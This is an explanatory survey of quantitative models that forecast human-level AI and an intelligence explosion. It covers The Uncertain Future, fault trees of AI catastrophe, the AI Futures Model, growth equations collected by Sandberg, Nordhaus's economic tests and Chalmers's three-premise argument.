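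### Enhanced researchers

The ninth question added a feedback loop to the model. If people became better at research, AI would arrive sooner. The developers were mainly interested in iterated embryo selection, a hypothetical technique in which scientists would create embryos, choose those with the genes they wanted, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, and repeat the process. Scientists could then complete several generations of selection in a laboratory without waiting for children to grow up.

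The note *A9 Math* measures progress in "research years". One research year is the work that 100,000 ordinary researchers do in a calendar year. The developers added the contribution of every embryo-selected researcher aged at least 20, and then multiplied the total by the effect of any other technology that made all researchers more productive. If S is the number of ordinary researchers that the embryo-selected ones are worth, and A is the effect of the other technologies, then

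research years per calendar year = A × (100,000 + S) / 100,000.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 embryo-selected researchers, each as productive as five ordinary ones, join 100,000 ordinary researchers. Together they do the work of 150,000 ordinary researchers. If other technologies make everyone 20 per cent more productive, the speed-up factor is 1.2 × 150,000 / 100,000, or 1.8. Ten calendar years then produce 18 years of research at the original rate, so AI arrives sooner.

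Embryo selection could not have this effect quickly. A child conceived in 2020 would not contribute until 2040, so most of the benefit would come near the end of the model's period. The developers also assumed that a million researchers working for one year achieve as much as a thousand working for a thousand years. This is very optimistic, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and large groups of researchers will often duplicate one another's work.

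The developers thus had a simple formula for how more capable researchers speed up research, the central mechanism of an intelligence explosion, but they applied it only to people. They also assumed that enhanced researchers would speed up work on AI but not work on enhancement itself, so the gains from enhancement did not compound. Applied to a million AI copies, each as good as an ordinary researcher, the formula would give 11 research years per calendar year. However, the formula ignored the growing difficulty of new discoveries, so this result is not a forecast of an intelligence explosion.

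### When the parts depend on one another

The developers admitted that their main simplification was to treat a user's uncertainty about each question as independent of the others. An illustrative calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose someone assigns these probabilities for 2050:

- human-level AI is possible in principle: 0.9
- no major disruption stops research: 0.8
- the necessary hardware exists: 0.7
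- the necessary software exists: 0.5

If all four are independent, the chance of human-level AI by 2050 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 25 per cent.

Suppose that hardware and software may be related, while everything else stays independent. Out of 100 possible futures, 70 have the hardware and 50 have the software. At least 20 must have both, because 70 and 50 add up to 20 more than 100. At most 50 can have both, if every future with the software also has the hardware. The joint probability therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and multiplying by 0.9 and 0.8 gives a final answer between about 14 and 36 per cent. The highest possible answer is two and a half times the lowest, even though the person's four estimates have not changed.

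The developers gave an example of how such a relationship could arise. A working copy of a brain might have to include every neuron, or a rough copy might be enough. A rough copy would require both less computing power and less advanced brain scanners, so hardware and knowledge would tend to be sufficient in the same futures. The true answer would then be nearer the top of the range.

The technologies are also connected more generally by the overall pace of progress. If a user misjudges that pace, all of them may arrive sooner than the user expects, or all may arrive later. The application therefore gave too little probability both to very early AI and to long stagnation, which partly undermined its purpose of drawing attention to futures that people tend to overlook.

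When several routes lead to the same result, related uncertainties instead lower its probability. If two routes with a 40 per cent chance each always succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would be 40 per cent, rather than the 64 per cent it would be if they were independent. The two routes in the application could not be completely independent, because the first question covered both, and neither can work if human-level AI is impossible in principle. A forecaster who ignores such connections may be too low on one part of a model and too high on another, and cannot correct this by adjusting the final answer in one direction.

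The developers thought estimating by parts was useful because it gave users a second way to reach an answer. Users could compare the application's result with their own overall impression, and if the two were very different, at least one had to be wrong. The overall impression might be the better of the two, because it could include information that none of the application's questions covered.

### What the final curve showed

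The application's last graph was easy to misread because it showed the chance that either human-level AI or a disaster had interrupted "business as usual" by a given year. The note *A10 Math* combines these two chances in the same way as the two routes to AI. Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, had estimated the risk of war between major nuclear powers at 1 per cent a year, which amounts to about 45 per cent over 60 years. If a user assumed that every such war would halt AI research, and also gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance by 2070, the final curve would reach about 73 per cent. Someone who read that as the chance of AI would be badly mistaken, since a higher risk of disaster also made the curve rise faster. The previous graph showed the dates for AI alone.

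Small differences in a yearly risk also have large effects over 60 years. The developers entered a range of about 0.2 to 5 per cent a year for Hellman. Over 60 years, the lower figure gives an 11 per cent chance of war and the higher one gives 95 per cent.

The calculation ended when human-level AI arrived, when a disaster happened, or in 2070. The developers explained that they stopped it at AI because machine minds could be copied with all their learning intact, and because Good's intelligence explosion might follow. But they did not ask how likely an explosion was. Two people who agreed on a 50 per cent chance of AI by 2070 could still put the chance of AI arriving by then and leading to an explosion anywhere from almost zero to 50 per cent.

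Rayhawk and colleagues' paper includes no test of whether people made better forecasts with the application than without it. The general approach has some support from Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), who examined five famous AI predictions and listed among the lessons that models are superior to expert judgement. This support is limited because they chose only five cases, and because the inputs to The Uncertain Future were themselves judgements.

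### Fault trees for an AI catastrophe

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum went beyond the arrival of AI in *A model of pathways to artificial superintelligence catastrophe for risk and decision analysis* (2017). They used a fault tree, a method engineers use to study accidents in complex systems. The analyst puts the accident at the top and works downwards, asking at each level what would have to happen to cause it. The analyst joins conditions with an "and" gate if all of them must hold, or with an "or" gate if any one is enough.

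The Uncertain Future used the same logic as Barrett and Baum's tree, but without the diagram. Hardware, knowledge and possibility in principle were all required (an "and" gate), while either of the two routes to AI was enough (an "or" gate). Barrett and Baum's tree has a catastrophe at the top and concentrates on superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement, so it starts roughly where The Uncertain Future stopped. It covers both the properties of the AI and how people develop and manage it. Barrett and Baum also added influence diagrams to show where an intervention might reduce the risk.

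A tree of this kind can help compare interventions even before anyone puts numbers in it. If a safeguard blocks only one branch of an "or" gate, the catastrophe can still happen through another. If it reliably blocks one condition of an "and" gate, it stops everything that depends on that gate. Barrett and Baum took the structure from published work on AI risk and offered it as a foundation for later calculations. Those calculations can only be as good as the probabilities supplied, and the tree omits any route to disaster that the earlier writers had not thought of.

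Assuming independence is especially dangerous here. Suppose that a catastrophe requires two safeguards to fail, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. If both could fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure, such as a company neglecting both in its hurry to release a product, the chance could be as high as 10 per cent.

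Multiplying very uncertain probabilities can also hide how uncertain the result is. If a forecaster thinks each of three steps in a chain is equally likely to have a probability of 100 per cent or 1 per cent, the average for each step is 50.5 per cent. If the three are independent, the average for the whole chain is about 13 per cent. Yet in seven of the eight possible combinations, the chain's probability is 1 per cent or less. A government that sees only the 13 per cent figure will not learn that nearly all of it comes from the one combination in which every step is certain, or that finding out more about one step could greatly change the estimate.

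### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that it published in 2025. Rayhawk and colleagues wanted to replace single stories of this kind, though the project used forecasting models to support its scenario. In December 2025 the project released an improved model of when AI will reach important levels of ability and how fast it will improve afterwards.

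The project divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI takes over the programming work of an AI company. In the second, it also gains "research taste", the project's term for the ability to choose good experiments and interpret the results. In the third, automated researchers improve AI until it becomes superintelligent. The model outputs dates for these milestones, and therefore also the time between them. A user can thus get an early date for automated programming but a slow takeoff, which The Uncertain Future could not represent.

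The two projects treat their inputs in much the same way. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), readers who disagree with the project's guesses can replace them with their own. The project's forecasters say that their overall view rests on many considerations, and that a model lets them set these out openly instead of weighing them all in their heads. They also expect it to make new evidence easier to include. The new model put full automation of programming a few years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Because they had published a model and not only a date, readers could see which assumption had changed.

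Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about feelings dressed up as numbers applies to all three models. Dividing a guess into ten smaller guesses does not create evidence, and the calculations can make the result look more reliable than it is. The complaint is strongest for inputs that nobody knows how to measure, such as Searle's 5 per cent, and weaker for computing power per dollar, which has a long record. Research taste is in between, because researchers can compare the experiments that people and machines choose, but they do not agree on a unit for how much better one choice is than another.

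Letting readers change the inputs also has a limit, because the equations stay the same. Readers can choose a low value for research taste if they think it matters little, but they have to build another model if they think AI progress depends on something the project left out.

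## Sandberg's 2010 review of growth models

Growth equations can describe how fast technology would improve once machines did the research, a stage that The Uncertain Future left out. Anders Sandberg collected more than a dozen growth models from economics, computer science and population research in his 2010 review, which also listed nine meanings of "technological singularity". Sandberg thought the models might matter less for their predictions than for exposing their authors' assumptions. An author can claim in prose that better machines will speed up research without saying by how much, but has to choose a number to write the claim as an equation. Critics can then change that number to see whether the conclusion still holds.

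### One equation, three kinds of growth

Many of the models are variations on one equation:

X′ = gX^φ.

X is the amount of knowledge or technology, X′ is the speed at which it grows, and g is a positive constant. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects further progress. If X rises by 1 per cent, X′ rises by about φ per cent, so φ is an elasticity. When φ is 0, researchers add the same amount of knowledge every year. Earlier discoveries speed up later ones when φ is positive and slow them down when it is negative.

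If X starts at 1, there are three kinds of solution:

- For φ below 1, X = (1 + (1 − φ)gt)^(1/(1 − φ)). Knowledge keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls.
- For φ equal to 1, X = e^(gt). Knowledge grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate.
- For φ above 1, X = (1 − (φ − 1)gt)^(−1/(φ − 1)). The percentage growth rate keeps rising, and X becomes infinite when t = 1/(g(φ − 1)).

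The last case is a finite-time singularity, meaning that the solution reaches infinity at a definite date. With g = 0.1, knowledge starts by growing at 10 per cent a year whatever the value of φ, but the paths then separate:

| φ | Year 10 | Year 19 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 12 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 148 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 1,024 | infinite |
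| 1.5 | 4.0 | 400 | infinite from year 20 | |

After ten years, the curves for exponents of 1 and 1.1 differ by only about 5 per cent. A forecaster with a decade of imperfect data could hardly tell them apart, although only the curve for 1.1 ever reaches infinity, in year 100.

Hakenes and Irmen instead chose φ on theoretical grounds. They required that knowledge never become infinite at a finite date, and that it never be exactly zero at a finite date in the past. The first condition rules out values above 1 and the second rules out values below 1, leaving only φ = 1, which gives exponential growth. Sandberg objected that a simple model of a complicated process need not hold for all time, since it might describe the next 30 years well but fail in year 40.

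Philippon (2023) found in *Additive Growth* that, across countries and periods, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grows by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If X stands for productivity, this means φ is about 0, far below the threshold for an explosion.

But people did the research during the period Philippon studied. If machines take it over and their total research capacity grows in proportion to X, gX replaces g in the equation, and the exponent rises from φ to φ + 1. Growth is then exponential if φ is 0 and leads to a singularity if φ is above 0. Full automation could therefore cause explosive growth even if discoveries became no easier to make. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a model in which AI does all the research, and mentions that including both human and AI labour is possible but slightly more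 complicated.

### Feedback through population and capital

The economist Michael Kremer built one of the best-known models with a finite-time singularity. He assumed that more people produce more inventions, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population. He also assumed that income per person stays at subsistence level, so better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones. Together these assumptions make the population grow at a rate proportional to its square, as in the equation above with φ = 2. Kremer tested the implication that larger populations should grow at faster percentage rates, and found that they did for most of history.

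The population curve that failed when people began to have fewer children was similar. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a version in 1960 that reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), population began to fall behind their curve around 1993, later than Sandberg's date for the break in such curves. The fall in births broke one link in Kremer's feedback loop, because people no longer turned extra output into extra children. Machines might restore that link, because a company that earns more from its AI systems can buy more hardware to run them.

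Several weak feedbacks can also combine to produce a singularity. Sandberg describes a model with a fixed population in which research depends on both knowledge and capital. If 1 per cent more knowledge speeds up research by θ per cent, and 1 per cent more capital speeds it up by β per cent, a singularity can occur whenever θ + β is greater than 1. Values of 0.6 and 0.5 would be enough, although neither feedback could cause a singularity alone. The feedbacks combine because better technology raises output and people invest part of that output in more capital, so capital grows along with knowledge.

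### Solomonoff's research community

Ray Solomonoff had already applied similar reasoning to AI in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He imagined a machine with about the problem-solving ability of a person in fields such as mathematics and computer science. Training the first one would be expensive, but engineers could cheaply copy its memory into other machines. From then on, money spent on hardware would buy more researchers.

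Let C be the size of the research community, counting people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. If R is the rate of spending on AI, then

C′ = Rx and (ln x)′ = AC.

The first equation means that spending adds researchers, and adds them faster as computing gets cheaper. The second means that computing gets cheaper at a faster percentage rate as the community grows. Solomonoff assumed that the original community doubled x every four years, so A = ln 2 / 4, or about 0.173.

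The second equation can also be written as x′ = ACx. Dividing it by the first gives dx/dC = AC/R, and integrating from the starting point gives x = 1 + A(C² − 1)/(2R). Putting this back into the first equation leaves

C′ = R + A(C² − 1)/2.

Once C is large, the squared term dominates, as in Kremer's model, and C reaches infinity for any positive R. If R = 1, one year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has. In the exact solution, C reaches infinity after about 4.5 years for R = 1, 11.0 years for R = 0.1 and 21.4 years for R = 0.01. Solomonoff printed times five to seven weeks longer (4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years), and Sandberg repeated his figures.

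Spending a hundredth as much money thus delays the singularity by only 17 years. Most of the growth comes at the very end. With R = 0.1, the community takes almost ten years to grow to ten times its original size, then about one more year to reach a hundred times its original size.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equivalent to one brain cost $10 million in 1985, and that 10,000 such machines would match the world's computer scientists. If prices kept falling, the 10,000 machines would cost $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year would then make R equal to 0.1, and the singularity would follow about 11 years later. This date also depended on someone having written the software by 2025. Solomonoff thought that a general theory of problem solving, which he saw as the main bottleneck, might take from one to 50 years.

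He did not expect the research community to become infinite, writing that such infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and settled for growth "of at least 100". He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, which had so far required radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

Solomonoff's model assumes that every doubling of computing power per dollar takes the same amount of research. Good did not discuss the possibility that each doubling gets harder. If each takes 2^b times as much research as the one before, C′ is proportional to C^(2/(1 + b)) for large C. The exponent is above 1 when b is below 1, so the model still produces a singularity as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last. If each takes exactly twice as much, growth is only exponential.

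### Kurzweil and Moravec

Kurzweil used two quantities, world knowledge W and the speed V at which technology improves. More knowledge makes technology improve faster, and better technology produces knowledge faster, so W grows exponentially. He then assumed that the resources available for computing also grow exponentially for separate reasons, which gives

W′ = ke^(ct)W.

The percentage growth rate of knowledge now grows exponentially. Sandberg wrote the solution as proportional to exp(Ct²), but integrating the equation gives the exponential of an exponential, which rises much faster. Knowledge is still finite at every date.

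Sandberg questioned why computing resources should grow independently of knowledge. If knowledge makes the economy richer, some of the extra wealth will probably pay for computers. If resources rise in proportion to even a small power of W, such as W^0.1, then W′ is proportional to W^1.1 and the equation has a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil's model avoids this only because it omits the feedback from knowledge to resources, which his own account of progress makes plausible.

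Hans Moravec assumed that computer speed V equals e^X, where X is world knowledge. If a fixed number of people do all the research and knowledge grows steadily, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Moravec then added the computers to the research effort, so knowledge grows at the rate X′ = 1 + e^X, where 1 is the human contribution and e^X is the machines'. In this model, computer speed becomes infinite exactly one Moore's law doubling time (18 months, for example) after machines first contribute as much as people.

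Moravec thought this link between knowledge and speed was probably far too optimistic, so he tried weaker ones, and many of them still led to singularities. Two of Sandberg's examples show that a small change in the equation can determine whether there is a singularity. With X starting at 1, X′ = X(1 + ln X) keeps X finite for ever, while X′ = X(1 + (ln X)²) makes it infinite at t = 1.57. At t = 1, the curve that stays finite is still ahead, at 5.6 compared with 4.7.

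Kurzweil thought it hard to justify an exponent above 1 in theory, and tentatively ruled out faster growth because infinite information seemed so unlikely. This is a weak reason for choosing an equation, because physical limits might not stop growth until long after it had transformed the world.

### Machines that replace workers

Sandberg describes a 1998 model in which Robin Hanson obtained very fast growth without any exponent above 1. In the model, computers at first complement human labour, which tends to raise the demand for skilled workers. Machines that can do the whole job exist but initially cost too much. As their price falls, employers start to buy them in place of workers, and human wages fall along with the price of the machines.

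Once this happens in Hanson's model, the economy grows at least ten times as fast as before and doubles in months instead of years. This is partly because Hanson assumed computer technology improves faster than other technology, and partly because factories can build machine workers to meet demand, while people take about two decades to grow up. The switch could take only a few years if computer prices kept falling at their usual rate. Hanson also expected the number of machine minds to grow so fast that each would have less and less to live on. Whether people became richer would depend on whether they kept a constant share of the capital.

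Output in this model accelerates because the supply of workers does. Technology does not improve faster as the economy grows, so there is no intelligence explosion in Good's sense. Sandberg noted that adding faster technological progress would speed up the transition further. The result depends mostly on machines becoming close substitutes for people across the economy. If some essential tasks still needed human workers, the scarcity of those workers would slow the rest of the economy.

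### Two million years of world output

Hanson also looked for precedents in economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted a series of exponential "modes" to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. In this model, the economy grows at a steady rate for a long time and then switches to a much faster one. Earlier modellers had fitted single accelerating curves to such data.

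His preferred version has three modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The average error was 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best single curve with a singularity, which reached infinity in 2004. Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next transition brought a similar increase, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson gave several possible dates for the transition, including 2067, 2075 and 2120, depending on which past mode he used as a guide.

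These forecasts are based on two or three past jumps, and they changed considerably as Hanson revised his data and method. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) gave a doubling time of one month to four years for the next growth mode. The estimate in weeks comes from a May 2000 revision. Hanson also tested his method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. His preferred model then predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but it grew 37-fold. A simpler model, the sum of four exponentials, predicted 35-fold growth.

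World growth has not accelerated since 2000 as Hanson's fit required. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12 per cent a year, which the world has never reached. Hanson explained that the economy was still in the middle of a slow transition from farming to industry. His equation implies a doubling time of about 12 and a half years in 2020, the midpoint of that transition. But world output took from 2000 to 2019 to double, according to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

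David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used similar data but came to a different account of history. He fitted an equation equivalent to one with φ = 1.55 and added random shocks to represent events such as epidemics. On his curve, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are mild fluctuations in one long acceleration. In his model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, and the probability that no explosion ever happens is about 10^−69.

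That probability is meaningful only if the equation is right, so Ord and colleagues' point about flawed arguments fully applies here. Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He did not believe that output would become infinite, but thought it might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

Recent growth has also been slower than these models suggest. Without the random shocks, an exponent of 1.55 and a singularity 28 years away imply that output should have grown at an annual rate of about 6.5 per cent in 2019. Output that doubles in 19 years grows at only 3.7 per cent a year. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post on the same history, lists a doubling that took 15 years and ended in 1975, followed by one that took 20. Both Hanson and Roodman therefore have to treat the slower growth of recent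 decades as a temporary departure from the pattern.

### When hardware arrives before software

Many of these models assume that AI follows once computing power is cheap enough. In October 2010 Carl Shulman and Sandberg gave a talk at a conference in Munich about what would happen if AI did not follow. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from the common argument that hardware will exceed the power of the brain within decades, that someone will write human-level software within about two decades of that, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

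Critics usually attack the second step, because having powerful hardware does not mean knowing how to program it. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's summary of the talk, gives evidence on both sides. Better hardware had allowed large improvements in chess and computer vision. But hardware capacity had increased a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Shulman and Sandberg suggested that AI might depend on a few rare insights that more money and people could not speed up.

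Shulman and Sandberg concluded that the later the software came, the more sudden the explosion would be. If researchers write the software as soon as hardware permits, the first human-level AI will need one of the largest computers in the world. Its owners will have little spare capacity for copies, and the growth of hardware will limit the explosion at first. If the software takes decades longer, hardware will have become cheap, and the owners could run many copies, or much faster ones, almost immediately. They called this spare capacity a "hardware overhang".

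Solomonoff's equation gives a rough idea of the difference. With R = 0.1, the time from human-level AI to the singularity is 11 years. If the software arrives 20 years late and the price of computing has halved every four years, the same budget buys 32 times as much, so R is 3.2 and the time falls to 2.7 years. People would have 20 more years to prepare, but Sandberg feared that they would not use them, because decades of disappointing progress would make a breakthrough seem unlikely. He thought a sudden explosion would also give AI projects a strong incentive to compromise on safety in order to be first.

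The argument leaves out the difference between creating an AI system and running it. Training a modern system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a company that has just trained a system can already run many copies, and an early breakthrough could therefore also come with a kind of overhang. The roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of July 2026 show how many copies a company can run at once, though they were not capable of taking over AI research.

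### Infinite answers and selected events

Sandberg did not think a singularity was a reason to reject an equation. Newton's theory of gravity also produces an infinity when the distance between two point masses falls to zero, but astronomers still use it to predict orbits. The infinity marks where the theory no longer applies. In a growth model, it suggests that some factor left out of the equation will become important before the predicted date of the singularity.

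That factor might be a shortage of energy or materials, but it need not take effect early. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that exponential models eventually fail too. A model of explosive growth will probably fail sooner, but the quantity may have risen just as high by then. A model that fails after technology has improved a millionfold would still have described an intelligence explosion.

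One model in the review, by the physicist Geoffrey West and his colleagues, includes a way for growth to fail and recover. They found that larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person, which makes their growth accelerate towards a singularity. They expected a city to run short of resources before reaching it and collapse, unless an innovation relaxed the limit and started a new cycle. Each cycle would be shorter than the last, so people would need major innovations more and more often.

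Sandberg was more critical of attempts to extrapolate from lists of historical turning points. Gerald Hawkins, for example, proposed an equation for "mindsteps", his term for fundamental changes in human thinking. The equation is based on five events and converges on 2053. Modis fitted one of his S-curves to evolutionary turning points from several sources and placed the present about halfway along it. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major change doubles every decade.

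Anyone who lists historical turning points has to decide what counts as one. People know more about recent events and may find them more dramatic because they are recent, so a list can show acceleration even if none occurred. People who already believe in a singularity are also more likely to fit curves that contain one.

Even with good data, fitting a curve to history has a more serious limitation, because it assumes that the singularity is part of a long process already under way. An intelligence explosion need not be part of such a process, so Sandberg thought that this kind of historical data could probably neither support nor refute it. In a 2011 summary, *Models of different categories of technological singularity*, he called the usefulness of the fits "debatable".

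Sandberg was most confident that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth in many different models. He also concluded that growth would probably be extremely fast if people could copy skilled minds cheaply. But he found a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion itself could occur, and thought this might be the hardest problem in the subject. Solomonoff and Moravec had shown what would follow if machines counted as extra researchers, but neither explained how much better at research a more intelligent machine would be.

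### Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in American economic data. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) defined the singularity as the time when economic growth exceeds 20 per cent a year. He published the final version in 2021.

The results of Nordhaus's model depend on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If computers become 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using more than 1 per cent more computing per worker, the elasticity is above 1, and computers' share of total spending grows. If the elasticity is below 1, their share shrinks, and growth eventually depends on whatever is still scarce. Nordhaus gave the example of food, which consumers still need however much they love their iPhones.

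When the elasticity is above 1, almost all output eventually comes from information capital, his term for computers, software and similar equipment. This capital keeps getting more productive, and firms reinvest part of the output in more of it. The growth rate is then h + s(Y/K), where h is the rate at which information technology improves, s is the share of output saved, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Because Y/K rises exponentially, growth accelerates without limit. In a simulation with h at 10 per cent a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth became explosive after about 70 years.

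Wages in that simulation also grew explosively, because people were assumed to remain useful alongside the machines. Hanson agrees that growth could be extremely fast, but he assumes that machines can do the same work as people for less, so wages fall in his model.

Nordhaus then applied six tests, using data up to about 2015:

| What he looked for | What he found |
|---|---|
| An elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: it is close to 1 |
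| Rising productivity growth | No: growth peaked in the 1950s |
| A rising share of income going to capital | Yes: on trend, it reaches the level needed for 20 per cent growth around 2100 |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | No: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| A rising share of information capital in total capital | Yes, but the threshold is more than a century away |
| Hidden productivity gains, visible in industries outside information technology | No broad acceleration |

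Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods whose prices fell quickly. In general they were doing the opposite, which slowed total growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that computers were not causing explosive growth by 2015, but much weaker evidence about machines that can do research. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, observes that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus had set aside models in which knowledge speeds up its own growth, partly because productivity had not accelerated in recent years. Most of his tests therefore do not address Good's mechanism.

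The elasticity of substitution may also change, since it describes how firms used the computers of the time, most of which complemented workers. In Hanson's model, the data would look ordinary until machines became cheap enough to replace people, and the economy would then change within a few years. Extending a slow trend to 2100 cannot predict such a switch. Nordhaus himself thought that superintelligent machines could automate tasks faster than people invented new ones, though he called this highly speculative.

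Roodman also challenged the idea that steady growth is the normal state. He argued that economists can readily explain accelerating growth, because a larger economy produces more ideas and everyone can use them. Standard models produce constant growth only when the modeller assumes that some input, such as population, grows at a fixed rate. Growth can accelerate even if ideas are getting harder to find, provided that knowledge, capital and labour together have increasing returns. But American output per person has in fact grown steadily, by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820.

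### Newer work on the exponent

Economists and AI forecasters still disagree widely about how much AI will increase growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares scenarios based on published forecasts. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates imply that AI will add about 0.12 per cent a year to output over ten years. At the high end, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more by the end of the decade, well above Nordhaus's threshold.

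*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes testing directly whether the exponent is above 1. The analyst uses a series of AI capability measurements to estimate the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. They repeat this over a moving window of dates, and report an exponent above 1 only if the estimate exceeds 1 by more than the likely statistical error. A claim that a singularity is coming also requires evidence that outside limits will not constrain growth.

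The result depends on how the analyst measures capability. In Moravec's model with human researchers only, the same progress gives an exponent of 0 when measured by knowledge, which grows by the same amount each year, and an exponent of 1 when measured by computer speed, which grows exponentially. Likewise, a benchmark score that rises in a straight line might correspond to steady or exponential growth in what the system can do for AI research, and an analyst can't tell which from the score.

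Even with an ideal measure, the date would remain very uncertain. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (October 2026) treats the timing of an explosion as random and examines the limits on detecting one. The simple equation shows why a single date can mislead. Suppose g is 0.1 and a researcher estimates φ at 1.1, plus or minus 0.1. The central estimate puts the singularity 100 years away, but it would be 50 years away if φ were 1.2 and would never happen if φ were 1.0.

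## Chalmers's 2010 argument in premises

In 2010, Sandberg found many equations for the growth of technology but hardly any account of how an intelligence explosion would happen. Chalmers offered one the same year, without collecting data or building a growth model. He set out the case for an explosion as three premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a particular premise and accept the consequences.

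### The three premises

Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine intelligence, and each premise of his argument is about reaching the next level. He used "AI" for human-level AI, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he defined as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

| Premise | Claim | Time limit | Main support |
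|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | There will be AI | "Before long": within centuries | People could copy the brain |
| Extension | If there is AI, AI+ will follow | "Soon after": within decades | People could improve the method that produced AI |
| Amplification | If there is AI+, AI++ will follow | "Soon after": within decades | More intelligent systems design better systems |

If all three are true, superintelligence will exist within centuries unless what Chalmers calls a defeater gets in the way.

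Chalmers deliberately set generous time limits. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Generous limits make the premises easier to defend but the conclusion less informative about speed. If machines took 40 years to get from AI to AI+ and another 40 to reach AI++, all three premises would be true, but few people would call that an explosion.

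Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to superintelligence anyway. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers answered that these processes would be too slow, even given the argument's generous time limits. At three IQ points per decade, people would gain only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human.

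A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers listed disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He did not define a defeater as anything that prevents an explosion, because that would make the conclusion almost trivially true. But he admitted that the boundary is blurred. A shortage of resources might be a defeater, or it might mean that the systems never had the ability. If chip factories could not keep up with the machines' designs, a defender could blame a defeater for what a critic would call a failure of the argument.

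### Building human-level AI

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such an emulation would be AI.

Several philosophers and scientists had argued that no computer could do this. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thought the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replied that his argument doesn't require AI to be an ordinary computer, so engineers could build a device that uses the same processes. John Searle had objected that running a program is not the same as thinking, but this doesn't affect Chalmers's argument, which measures intelligence purely by behaviour. The argument could still fail if something non-physical controls human behaviour and nobody can copy it. Chalmers saw little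 evidence for this but did not consider the matter settled.

He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the argument and then, in 2012, two special issues of commentary on it. In his *Introduction* to the first, Awret (2012) recalls that he and Chalmers settled on the idea at a party after a conference in Tucson. Chalmers replied to 26 contributions.

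Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom questioned the argument from evolution. Even if intelligent life were extraordinarily rare, anyone around to notice would find that it had evolved on their own planet, so its evolution here is weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Chalmers accepted that this and other doubts were serious enough to give evolution only a secondary role. Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate. Chalmers expected people to simulate individual cells and their connections by the end of this century, and allowed another century for the remaining structure and one more for the body and its surroundings. He acknowledged that these were guesses, but a critic who relies on complexity has to explain why three centuries would not be enough.

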